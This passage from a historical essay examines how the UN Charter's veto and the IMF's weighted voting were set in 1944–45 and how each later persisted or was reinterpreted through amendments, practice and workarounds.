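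France owed its seat largely to Churchill. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think he wanted another European power to balance American influence in the Western camp. James says Britain wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and a second colonial empire on the Council. Both explanations may be true. The French declined to co-sponsor the San Francisco conference because they wanted to remain free to propose amendments, and before it opened they signalled that they might not take the permanent seat. Stettinius pressed them to reconsider. Once French leaders saw that others would have a veto anyway, they wanted one too, and the smaller states lost a potential champion. A French diplomat pointed out that the veto could stop the Council from "meddling unduly" in France's own affairs.

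China got its seat mainly because of Roosevelt. He had counted China among the world's future policemen since early in the war, and the United States wanted a counterweight in Asia. Stalin's government had little respect for Chiang Kai-shek's, and the British were keener on France.

The scope of the veto was also less certain than its existence. For most of 1944, three of the four great powers supported some version of a rule that would have stopped a permanent member from vetoing action in a dispute to which it was a party. The rule failed because the Soviet Union resisted it and Roosevelt had second thoughts. The Soviet Union probably would not have joined on those terms, so the outcome may have been settled from the start. The right to discuss a dispute without a veto looks much more like luck, since it depended on Stalin overruling his foreign minister.

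The common claim that the Charter froze the real distribution of power in 1945 is fair for the American and Soviet seats. It is less accurate for Britain, which was still a world power but already in relative decline. It does not fit France, most of which had been under German occupation until the summer of 1944, or China, where Japanese troops still held large areas while the conference met. In 1946 the political scientist William Fox called two of the five permanent members "second-class members of the first-class group".

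The Charter preserved a wartime alliance and the partners its strongest members wanted. It gave all five permanent members the same veto, although they were very unequal in strength. The amendment rule has protected France's seat as firmly as the American one.

### Why would a victor accept rules at all?

The United States was by far the strongest country in the world in 1945. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, to explain why such a country would want institutions that limited its power. A state that has just won a major war can expect its lead to shrink. It could dominate other states while it is still ahead, or withdraw from their affairs. Ikenberry thinks it often does better to offer a bargain in which it accepts limits on how it uses its power and weaker states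 accept the order it prefers.

Under this bargain, weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned. The victor gets cooperation without spending resources to compel it, and rules that may still favour it after its lead has gone. But the bargain works only if the weaker states believe the victor's promises. Ikenberry argues that democracies make more believable promises because other governments can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. Institutions also help, because they become harder to abandon as more states organise their affairs around them. This argument applies Pierson's idea of increasing returns to world order.

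Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that the restraint is real. John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that institutions largely reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. On this view, a victor follows the rules when they suit it, and weaker states go along because they have little choice. Realists also argue that the American-led order held together after 1945 because its members feared the Soviet Union.

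The veto seems to support the realists. It meant that the Security Council could never order the United States to do anything against its will, and two senators in the American delegation do not seem to have thought they were binding their country. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, was "thrilled" by how conservative the arrangement was from a nationalist point of view. Tom Connally, a Democrat, told the smaller states that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union instead.

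Still, the Americans made some concessions they could have refused. They accepted an Assembly where their vote counted the same as any other, and they defended the right to discuss disputes they might have preferred to keep off the agenda. During the argument over abstention, American leaders worried that smaller states might withdraw their support if the great powers exempted themselves completely. Ikenberry's evidence is also stronger outside the UN, in the economic institutions and alliances the United States formed with other democracies.

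Ikenberry's point about advantages that outlast a victor's lead fits Article 108 very well. However much its relative power declines, the United States can keep its seat and its veto just by refusing to ratify an amendment that would remove them. But the article also gives this protection to Russia, China and France. Ikenberry's theory explains why a victor would want an entrenched rule much better than it explains which other states received the rule's benefits.

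### The review conference that never met

The Dumbarton Oaks draft had no provision for a review conference. Smaller states that could not narrow the veto in 1945 pressed for a chance to reopen the Charter later, which led to Article 109. According to Time's *This Is It*, the most they could get was a possible future convention, with no fixed date and under rules that protected the great powers' control.

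The third paragraph of Article 109 was meant to make such a conference easier to call. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, which fell in 1955, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. Approval would then take a simple majority of UN members and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. The Charter guaranteed only this vote, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that a conference was scheduled for 1955.

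Many governments nevertheless expected the Charter to be revised. Truman told the closing session in San Francisco that it would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". Iraq's delegate said in 1955 that states that disliked some provisions had agreed to let them operate for a few years. Panama's delegate thought the founders had obviously believed the Charter would need review, according to the UN General Assembly's *547th Plenary Meeting* (1955).

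As early as 1946, Gromyko told other delegates that the Soviet government was categorically opposed to any amendment to the Charter, according to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*. By 1955 few governments outside the United States were pressing for a conference. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a confidential brief for that year's session, explains why. Other governments expected the Soviet Union to refuse any change to the veto. They also doubted, "quite aside from the USSR", that all the permanent members would ratify the changes that anti-colonial states wanted. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France were the strongest opponents of an immediate decision. Many governments feared that a conference would only make the Cold War worse.

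The State Department favoured a conference in principle, partly because it hoped world opinion might push the Soviet Union to ratify a few modest amendments. But it did not want one in 1956, an election year, and it had no firm position on what to change.

The decisive argument against hurrying probably came from Denmark's delegate, who pointed out that members had been free to propose amendments for ten years and none had. A lower voting threshold for calling a conference made little difference, because any change still needed the approval of two-thirds of the members and all of the permanent five. Bolivia's delegate went further and defended the veto itself, arguing that it had kept great powers from leaving the UN over Assembly resolutions they disliked. He cited France, which had recently withdrawn from the Assembly for a time but kept attending the Security Council.

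The Philippines' delegate disagreed. He said that if the UN was too weak to survive an honest examination of itself, it was "living on borrowed time".

Supporters of a review wanted the Assembly to decide at that session, when a simple majority was enough. Thailand's delegate explained that any later decision would need two-thirds. They proposed that the Assembly commit to holding a conference but leave the date open. A committee of all the members would suggest a time and report in 1957. Britain's delegate reassured doubters that the committee could say then that the time had not come. The Assembly adopted the plan on 21 November 1955, according to the UN General Assembly's *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members* (1956).

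The committee was still meeting in September 1967, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), but the conference has never taken place.

The permanent members lost nothing from the delay, because the veto stayed in force while the committee waited for a better moment. If a clause in the Charter had ended their special rights after ten years unless the members renewed them, the permanent members would have been the ones who needed an agreement. But the American Senate and Stalin would both very probably have rejected such a clause in 1945.

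## Bretton Woods: the currency rules that failed and the voting rules that lasted, 1944–1978

In July 1944, nine months before the San Francisco conference, delegates from 44 countries met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a monetary system for the post-war world. The conference drew 730 people, according to the National WWII Museum, and founded the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, required members to keep their currencies at fixed exchange rates and gave richer members more votes. The fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but weighted voting and the American veto survived.

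The American and British governments had done much of the work before the conference met. Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury and the economist John Maynard Keynes in London had each drafted a plan in 1941, and experts had since agreed on a joint statement, according to a preface to the conference transcripts from the Cato Institute.

### Setting the first quotas

In April 1943 White asked Raymond Mikesell to devise a quota formula that would give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. According to Mikesell's memoir, which Buira quotes in the chapter *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (c. 2002), White mainly wanted Roosevelt's "Big Four" to have the largest quotas, in an order that the president and the secretary of state had already agreed on.

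Mikesell produced this formula:

Quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income in 1940, R is the country's reserves of gold and foreign currency in 1943, and M and X are its average yearly imports and exports from 1934 to 1938. V is the gap between its highest and lowest yearly exports in that period. (An IMF history of the formula gives the weight on imports as 0.010, evidently a misprint for 0.10, because a revision in the 1960s halved the weights and left that one at 0.05.) A country with an income of $1,000 million, reserves of $100 million, imports and exports of $100 million each, and an export gap of $40 million would have a quota of (20 + 5 + 10 + 4) × 1.1, or $42.9 million.

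In the formula, income and reserves indicate how much a country can contribute, while imports and unstable exports indicate how much it may need to borrow, as a later IMF staff paper explains. But Mikesell admitted to taking "a certain amount of freedom" with the estimates to reach White's targets. When the conference's quota committee asked him to explain the figures, he talked for twenty minutes without revealing the formula. He thought the delegates could tell that the process was "more political than scientific".

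The final quotas appear in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), as officially printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large. The percentages below are shares of the total for the 44 countries with a listed quota.

| | White's target in 1943 | Quota in the Articles | Share of quotas | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2,900m | $2,750m | 31.3% | 27,750 | 28.0% |
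| United Kingdom | About half the US quota | $1,300m | 14.8% | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | Just under the UK | $1,200m | 13.6% | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | Somewhat less | $550m | 6.3% | 5,750 | 5.8% |

White got the ranking he wanted, although China's quota was less than half the Soviet one. France came fifth, with $450 million. The same five states hold the permanent seats on the Security Council, where their vetoes are identical, but in the IMF the United States had almost five times as many votes as China.

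The Soviet Union never signed the Articles, so it never used its votes. Its delegates were active at the conference and at the last minute pledged $1.2 billion to the World Bank, more than the organisers had expected, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *A World Bank for the Axis, too* (2013). One reason it didn't sign was that the Soviet government did not want to give the IMF the economic data required of members, according to a book review by the Center for Financial Stability. The IMF could begin without the Soviet Union because the Articles needed only the signatures of governments with 65% of the quotas. The Soviet Union was in a much stronger position to insist on a veto in the UN Charter, because the Charter's negotiators needed its agreement.

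The Articles also tied privileges to a member's rank by quota. The five members with the largest quotas each appointed an executive director to the board that runs the IMF's daily business, and the head office had to be in the country with the largest. Japan, an enemy in 1944, entered the top five in 1970 and began appointing a director. The conference's organisers had prepared for this kind of change by notionally reserving $2 billion of the World Bank's capital for countries not at Bretton Woods, among them Germany, Italy and Japan. By contrast, neither Germany nor Japan has obtained a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

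### How votes become vetoes

Each member received 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota. Panama's quota of $500,000 gave it 255 votes, nearly all of them basic. Small members lost much of their influence as quotas grew 37-fold while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. Basic votes fell from 12.4% of the total at the start to 2.1% when Buira was writing, even though 135 more countries had joined.

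*Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) defends weighted voting as essential for both institutions to work efficiently. Creditors would probably not lend on a large scale through a body in which borrowers could outvote them. But a vote costs every country the same, so it is a much heavier burden on a poor country. Low-income countries pay 26 times as much for voting power in the IMF, relative to the size of their economies, according to Druschke and Nievas (2026).

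Under the original Articles, changing quotas required four-fifths of all votes, and amending the Articles required three-fifths of the members, together holding four-fifths of the votes. Any member with at least 10% of the quotas could veto a uniform change in the gold value of all currencies. Three protections could change only if every member agreed, including the right to leave and the rule that no member's quota could change without that member's consent.

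The main voting thresholds today are below, with examples from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016). Special drawing rights (SDRs) are a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members.

| Majority needed | Examples | Share of all votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Most daily business | Depends on how many members vote |
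| 70% of all votes | Interest rates on SDRs; suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas; selling gold; creating SDRs; amending the Articles, with three-fifths of the members | More than 15% |

A member with more than 15% of the votes can block a proposal that needs 85%, even if every other government supports it. If a member with 15.1% withholds its votes, the others have only 84.9%, whereas a member with exactly 15% leaves them with the required 85%. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, as it does when the General Assembly votes on a Charter amendment.

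Other members can block such decisions together. In 2001 Japan, Germany and Britain had 17.15% of the votes between them, almost the same as the American share of 17.16%. But all three governments had to agree to block anything, while the United States could do so alone. It could not block a decision that needed 70% of the votes. Even with Japan and Germany it had only 29.34%, so it would have needed a fourth country.

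No member's quota can change without its consent, but its share of the total can still shrink if other members' quotas grow. If a country holds 10 of 100 units of quota and the other members' 90 units grow to 110, its share falls from 10% to 8.3%. To protect its share, a member must be able to block increases for others, and only the United States can do that alone.

### Fixed exchange rates and the dollar

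Under the original Articles, each member declared a "par value" for its currency, in gold or in US dollars of fixed gold weight. It had to keep ordinary currency trades on its territory within 1% of the rate that the par values implied. If the par values made a pound worth $4, a bank could sell pounds for between $3.96 and $4.04.

A government could change its currency's par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles did not define, and only after consulting the IMF. The IMF could not object until the changes added up to more than 10% of the original value. If a member went ahead over a valid objection, it normally lost the right to borrow, and the IMF could eventually make it leave.

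The United States met its obligations differently, by buying and selling gold with other governments at $35 an ounce. Under the Articles, a member counted as complying if it freely bought and sold gold to settle international payments. Other countries were willing to hold dollars as reserves because they could exchange them for American gold.

This arrangement undermined itself as trade grew. New gold was too scarce to supply the reserves that countries wanted, so they accumulated dollars, which they could do only if the United States paid out more abroad than it took in. But the more dollars they held, the harder it was to believe that the United States had enough gold to redeem them, and by the late 1960s it no longer did.

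Governments created SDRs to relieve the strain, and the negotiations also changed the voting rules. Finance ministers from ten leading economies met in Stockholm on 29 and 30 March 1968, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. France proposed a higher official price for gold, which Germany and Italy opposed. But the United States dropped its objections to another French demand, and the ministers agreed to give the Common Market, the six-country forerunner of the European Union, a veto in the IMF, *Time* reported. The amendment that followed required 85% of the votes for quota changes proposed in a general review and left the threshold for other quota changes at 80%. New Zealand's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* reprints the text.

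The 85% threshold entered the Articles a decade before 1978, partly as a concession to Europe. The United States had more than 20% of the votes and did not yet need it.

### August 1971 and the years of illegal floating

On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he had told his Treasury secretary to "suspend temporarily the convertibility of the dollar into gold" (*The end of Bretton Woods*, Peterson Institute). The United States never restored convertibility. That December the leading economies agreed on new exchange rates with more room to fluctuate, but these lasted little more than a year. By March 1973 the main currencies were floating, meaning that their prices moved with supply and demand.

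Floating a currency violated the IMF's Articles of Agreement, and the IMF had no power to approve it. Joseph Gold, the IMF's general counsel, wrote in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976) that no member was maintaining an effective par value by that year. He feared that the breaches might spread until governments abandoned legal rules for money altogether.

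The founders allowed only short emergency suspensions of the exchange-rate limits. The executive directors could unanimously suspend them for up to 120 days, and a four-fifths majority of the votes could extend the suspension by up to 240 days. After that, members had to amend the Articles. The new rules came more than six and a half years after Nixon's announcement, far beyond the 360 days the clause could cover. The penalties were no more useful, because the United States did not depend on the IMF for loans.

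### The bargain behind the 1978 amendment

Governments first tried to design another complete system. A committee of ministers and central bankers reported in June 1974 but left important gaps, partly because high oil prices and inflation had made members reluctant to take on new obligations. The lawyers then drafted a more modest amendment. Early drafts separated a transitional period from a permanent regime, but the final version dropped the distinction. Joseph Gold wrote that fixed rates were "not a promised land" that members must eventually reach.

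The amendment let each member choose its own exchange arrangements, as long as it did not tie its currency to gold. Members promised not to manipulate exchange rates for unfair advantage, and the IMF took on a duty to monitor their policies. The IMF could bring back a general system of par values only with 85% of the votes. The United States, which had ended the old system, had enough votes to block its return.

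Members were negotiating new quotas at the same time. They had agreed to double the share of the major oil exporters without reducing the share of other developing countries, so the industrial countries had to give up votes. The United States accepted a fall in its voting share from 20.75% to 19.96%. In return, the other members agreed to raise the 80% threshold for amendments and certain other decisions to 85%.

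With 19.96% of the votes, the United States would have lost its veto under the old 80% threshold, because the other members would have held 80.04%. Under the new 85% threshold, they were almost five percentage points short. The United States had given up less than one point of its voting share and could now lose nearly five more while keeping its veto. The amendment also increased the number of decisions that needed a special majority from 18 to 53, according to Buira.

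The other members probably agreed because they needed the amendment too. Most of them were breaking the Articles, and the United States still had enough votes to stop them from legalizing floating exchange rates. If it had waited until its share fell below 20%, it would have had much less to bargain with. The change is also harder to undo than it was to make, because raising the threshold took 80% of the votes and lowering it would take 85%.

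The US Congress approved the amendment and an increase in the American quota in the same law, *An Act To provide for amendment of the Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1976). The amendment took effect on 1 April 1978, according to the IMF's 1993 edition of the *Articles of Agreement*.

Members have used high voting thresholds to block quota increases, gold sales and new SDRs that had the support of most of the votes. Buira adds that these thresholds often discourage members from discussing a difficult subject at all. They also stopped members from ever creating the permanent council of ministers that the 1978 amendment allowed with 85% of the votes. The "Interim Committee" that was supposed to fill in until the council existed kept its name until 1999.

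### The unwritten rule about who leads

The Articles contain no rule on the nationality of the IMF's managing director, whom the executive directors choose by an ordinary majority of the votes. But the major industrial countries have an understanding that Europe picks the head of the IMF and the United States picks the head of the World Bank. Excluding acting heads, every IMF managing director has been European, from Camille Gutt of Belgium in 1946 to Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria in 2019, and every World Bank president has been American, from Eugene Meyer in 1946 to Ajay Banga in 2023.

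Europe does not have a completely free choice of IMF head. In 2000 the United States rejected Germany's first candidate, and the two governments argued in public before they settled on another German. Buira complains that most members have no real part in the decision, and he considers it "neocolonial" to assume that only a European can do the job.

This custom is some evidence against attributing the settlement's durability mainly to its amendment rules, since members could end it at the next vacancy without amending anything. It has survived because the countries that benefit have together held most of the votes, and because each side has a reason to support the other's candidate.

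### Why control outlasted the currency rules

The exchange-rate rules broke down 27 years after the conference. They obliged the United States to keep selling gold at a fixed price, whatever this did to its economy, and nobody could make it continue. The voting rules required much less of the United States, which could keep its veto simply by refusing any change that would remove it. This suggests that a founding rule is more likely to last if it gives the strongest member something it wants to keep than if it requires that member to bear a growing burden.

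Another explanation is that the voting rules lasted because they allowed shares to change. The American share of the votes fell by about a third between the founding and 1978, while the shares of Japan and Germany rose. A rule that guaranteed the United States 28% forever might have provoked other members to leave or ignore it. Both explanations seem right, but one applies to the distribution of votes and the other to the veto. The distribution adjusted slowly, while the United States kept its veto by renegotiating the threshold before its share fell too low to block decisions.

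Path dependence does not explain all of this. The United States was still the largest economy in the 1970s, and it had to negotiate again to keep its veto. Governments starting from scratch in 1976 might well have given it a similar veto. The attempts to reform quotas since 2006 are a better test of path dependence, because by then China's share of the world economy was far larger than its share of the votes.

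The IMF also became a different kind of institution under the same voting rules. It began as something like a credit cooperative, in which rich members borrowed as well as lent and so wanted reasonable terms. From the late 1970s until Buira wrote, no industrial country borrowed from it, so the countries with most of the votes were setting conditions for loans they did not expect to need.

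## How the UN changed without rewriting its central rule, 1946 onwards

UN members have amended the Charter three times, with changes that took effect in 1965, 1968 and 1973, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. Each time they changed how many states sit on a council or how many votes a decision needs. They have never amended the veto. But by the mid-1960s the UN worked quite differently from the organisation its founders had described, because its members had reinterpreted some rules and found ways around others.

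### The veto record

By August 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had together blocked 162 resolutions and the United States 95, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989. China used to veto rarely but now does so more often, usually together with Russia.

The breakdown below comes from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally that accompanies the handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. Its Russian and American totals are slightly lower. It ends four months earlier, and lists differ in how they count vetoes of single paragraphs and amendments.

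| | Vetoes before 1990 | Vetoes from 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total | Of these, on UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

These 320 vetoes blocked 265 proposals, because more than one permanent member sometimes vetoed the same proposal. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, by Sievers and Daws, counts 58 vetoed draft resolutions between 2000 and September 2025. Nineteen concerned the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Another 18 concerned Syria. Russia vetoed all 18, and China also vetoed ten of them.

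Veto totals exaggerate how often the Soviet Union obstructed the Council's work on peace and security. About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applications for UN membership, mostly between 1946 and 1961, when the Soviet government thought Western states were unfairly excluding its Eastern European allies. Some countries applied several times, and each veto was counted separately.

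By contrast, the early veto figures understate how often the United States helped defeat a draft. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against a draft generally counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. For two decades, so many Council members sided with the United States that it could usually defeat a draft without a veto, and it did not cast its first until 1970.

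The usual veto totals also leave out closed meetings, where permanent members cast 43 vetoes against candidates for secretary-general, according to Global Policy Forum. They leave out drafts that never reached a vote, too. Besides the "pocket veto", the United Nations' *Article 27* notes early occasions when the Council did not vote on a membership application that a permanent member could be expected to veto.

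### When an abstention counts as agreement

Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Read literally, this would let any of them block a resolution by abstaining, but the Council never settled on that reading. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain that it disliked but did not want to stop. In 1949 the Council recommended Israel for membership even though Britain abstained.

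South Africa later challenged the practice when the Council asked the International Court of Justice about the consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. It argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) rejected the argument. The Court said that a permanent member that wanted to block a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". It found that the Council's presidents and members, including the permanent ones, had long treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this.

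The judges added that the practice had continued unchanged after governments amended Article 27 in 1965. Governments could have used that amendment to make the text match the practice, but they replaced "seven" with "nine" in two places and kept the phrase "concurring votes".

The amendment also made abstention more significant. Before it, a resolution needed seven votes and the Council had only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to vote in favour. The ten elected members can supply the nine votes now required by themselves. They did so in December 1973 on a resolution about a Middle East peace conference, when four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

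The five permanent members had good reason to accept this reading. It let them show displeasure with a resolution without blocking it, and each could still vote no.

They were much less willing to narrow the veto. In April 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of decisions that the Security Council should treat as procedural, and therefore exempt from the veto. Four permanent members supported the list, but the Soviet Union did not, so the five agreed only to consult one another before important decisions.

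The "double veto" over what counts as procedural did weaken. France and the Soviet Union had used it jointly in June 1946, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Meeting Records*. In September 1950 seven members voted to invite a representative of the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan, and two permanent members voted against. The Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, insisted that the question was substantive. Gladwyn Jebb, the former British planner, was presiding and ruled that it was procedural, and the Council let his ruling stand.

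Van der Merwe and Hadshar argue that early habits like these may have shaped the veto's reach more than the Charter's text did. They say that within a couple of years both the United States and the Soviet Union had used the veto on matters other than war and peace. That is wrong about the United States, but the Soviet vetoes of new members support their broader point and show that practice can extend an entrenched right as well as soften it.

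### Uniting for Peace

Once the Soviet delegates ended their boycott of the Council in August 1950, they could veto any further action on Korea. The United States therefore proposed a way to take such matters to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. The Assembly adopted the plan, known as "Uniting for Peace", on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5.

The Uniting for Peace resolution applies when there appears to be a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Security Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree. The General Assembly can then take up the matter immediately. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or any nine Council members (originally seven). It can recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.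 A Council vote to summon the Assembly is procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it.

The Assembly used its new role in 1951 to condemn China's intervention in Korea and recommend an embargo. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed calls for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, which they were about to attack themselves. They then voted against an emergency session of the Assembly but could not prevent it. The Soviet Union voted for that session, but a few days later it voted against one on its own intervention in Hungary.

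The Assembly held eleven emergency sessions between 1956 and 2022, not all of them strictly under this procedure. The latest followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. After Russia vetoed a resolution in the Council, the Council voted to summon the Assembly over Russia's opposition. The Assembly then demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw its troops.

Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly could not force it to. Even under Uniting for Peace, the Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions or oblige any state to send troops, because the Charter lets it only recommend such measures. Britain and France did leave Egypt in 1956, but American financial pressure on Britain probably had more to do with it than the Assembly's vote.

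The procedure also favours whichever state can win a majority in the Assembly, which in 1950 was the United States. The United States lost that majority as new members joined. Since 1997 the Assembly has repeatedly reopened an emergency session on the Palestinian territories, sometimes directly after an American veto.

### Soldiers the Charter does not mention

Members never supplied the forces that the Charter had planned for the Security Council. The UN instead developed peacekeeping, although the Charter has no article on it. In classic peacekeeping, the UN sends soldiers, with the consent of the country concerned, to supervise a ceasefire or separate armies that have agreed to stop fighting.

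The UN sent its first military observers to the Middle East in 1948. The General Assembly created the first armed peacekeeping force, the United Nations Emergency Force, during the Suez crisis of 1956. By April 1965 the UN had also sent 20,000 troops to the Congo and had 6,000 in Cyprus, according to President Lyndon Johnson's *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter* (1965).

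The Soviet Union objected that only the Security Council could create armed forces. Its delegate said at the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) that the force in Egypt had been unlawful for seven years and that "an illegal action continues to be illegal". He wanted the countries that had attacked Egypt to pay for the force. Panama was worried that an emergency measure seemed to be turning into a permanent one.

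The International Court of Justice had advised in 1962 that these operations were legitimate UN expenses, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay their full shares. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the Assembly. The United States at first wanted to enforce this rule. By March 1965, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy was warning President Johnson in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that "practically no one wants a confrontation". That August, the United States stopped insisting on the rule.

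Permanent members have no veto in the General Assembly, but they could still refuse to pay for peacekeeping. Peacekeeping continued after this dispute over funding, but the Assembly in practice lost its power to start it. Since the early 1960s, the Security Council, where the veto applies, has authorised every new force.

Reliance on consent was also a weakness. Egypt asked the Emergency Force to leave in May 1967. The force left, and war broke out the following month.

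### From eleven seats to fifteen

African and Asian countries made up 13 of the UN's 51 members in 1945 and 61 of 114 by 1965, because many colonies had become independent. But they held only two of the Security Council's six elected seats and shared a third seat with other countries. The seats were distributed under an informal 1946 deal, and an American official told the Senate that "the gentlemen have been arguing about it" ever since. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, lists five deadlocked elections between 1955 and 1963 that ended with two countries each serving one year of the Charter's two-year term.

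In December 1963 the African and Asian members proposed adding four elected seats on the Security Council and raising the voting threshold from seven to nine. The resolution that the UN General Assembly (1963) adopted called the existing Council "inequitable and unbalanced". It reserved five of the ten elected seats for Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, two for Western Europe and other states, and one for Eastern Europe.

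France and the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to wait until everyone agreed. Ethiopia's delegate replied that his side had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted its position on record. The delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, thought talks with the permanent members should come after the vote. Voting first was good tactics, because a permanent member can block an amendment only by refusing to ratify it, which would mean openly thwarting most of the membership. The resolution needed 76 votes and passed by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions.

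The ratification dates below come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1966).

| | Vote on 17 December 1963 | Ratified in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| China (the government on Taiwan) | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The Soviet Union had said that no amendment could be lawful while the People's Republic of China was excluded from the UN, and that Beijing preferred to redistribute the existing seats. But Albania, Beijing's ally, read out a Chinese news agency report that accused the Soviet delegate of distorting China's position. Albania added that Beijing regarded African and Asian representation as separate from its own claim to a seat. The Soviet Union then had a much weaker excuse for opposing the new states.

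Fourteen months later the Soviet Union was the first of the permanent five to ratify. The American secretary of state told the Senate that the Soviets had never explained their change of position. Bundy attributed it mainly to pressure from African and Asian countries, which seems right, because the Soviet Union was competing with both China and the West for those countries' support.

France, a permanent member, had a more surprising reason to reform the Council, which came from the attempt to get around it through Uniting for Peace. The spokesman for the foreign affairs committee in the French National Assembly said that the General Assembly had taken on too much since then, and that a more representative Council would be a necessary counterweight. The French foreign minister and his deputy made the same case.

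Britain was willing to ratify but at first waited for the United States out of courtesy. Johnson said the United States had abstained in 1963 so that it could study the proposal freely. Bundy summarised the practical case for ratifying, which was that without new seats, African and Asian states would "raid" the seats of Western Europe and Latin America, and the United States would get the blame for any delay.

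American officials also concluded that the change was safe. Under the old rules, five of eleven members could defeat a draft without a veto by withholding their support. Under the new rules it took seven of fifteen, nearly the same proportion. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, told senators that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto. Schwelb pointed out that this assumed Britain, France and the United States would vote together. His doubts were justified, because the United States has cast all its vetoes since the enlargement, though disputes over southern Africa and Israel would have caused trouble in a smaller Council too.

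After decolonisation, the new states had enough votes to adopt an amendment, but they could not make a permanent member ratify it. So they asked for seats that would take very little power from the permanent five. President Johnson could assure the Senate that the amendments "fully protect the basic interests of the Permanent Members".

### The 2022 rule on explaining a veto

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed the resolution on Ukraine, the Assembly adopted a proposal from Liechtenstein without a vote. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The change did not require amending the Charter, because the Assembly controls its own agenda.

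The rule has not made vetoes rarer. Sievers and Daws count 17 drafts vetoed between its adoption and September 2025, or about five a year. The average from 2000 until its adoption was just under two. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and nobody can count the vetoes that governments decided against to avoid defending them in public. Even with the rule in place, Russia and China vetoed another draft in April 2026.

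The Assembly cannot overturn a veto by debating it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly debated the veto the next month, but the panel still closed. After the United States vetoed Palestinian membership in April 2024, the Assembly used its emergency session to give the Palestinian delegation more rights to take part in its meetings, though not a vote.

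### What the permanent members let through

Members of an institution seem able to reinterpret an entrenched rule when the new reading leaves the rule's beneficiaries at least as free as before. For that reason, the permanent members accepted that an abstention does not block a resolution, while the 1949 list of procedural decisions failed because it would have narrowed their veto. Additions such as more elected seats or a compulsory debate after a veto can succeed if enough other states want them and the veto stays intact.

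Moving work to another body is the most ambitious of these methods, because it can go ahead despite a permanent member's objection. But the General Assembly could use only its own powers, and it needed money from some of the governments it was trying to bypass.

The new states gained a great deal from the changes they could get, including half of the elected seats on the Security Council, which has not grown since. Those gains may also have made it less urgent for them to challenge the veto directly.

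## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to a permanent treaty, 1946–2026

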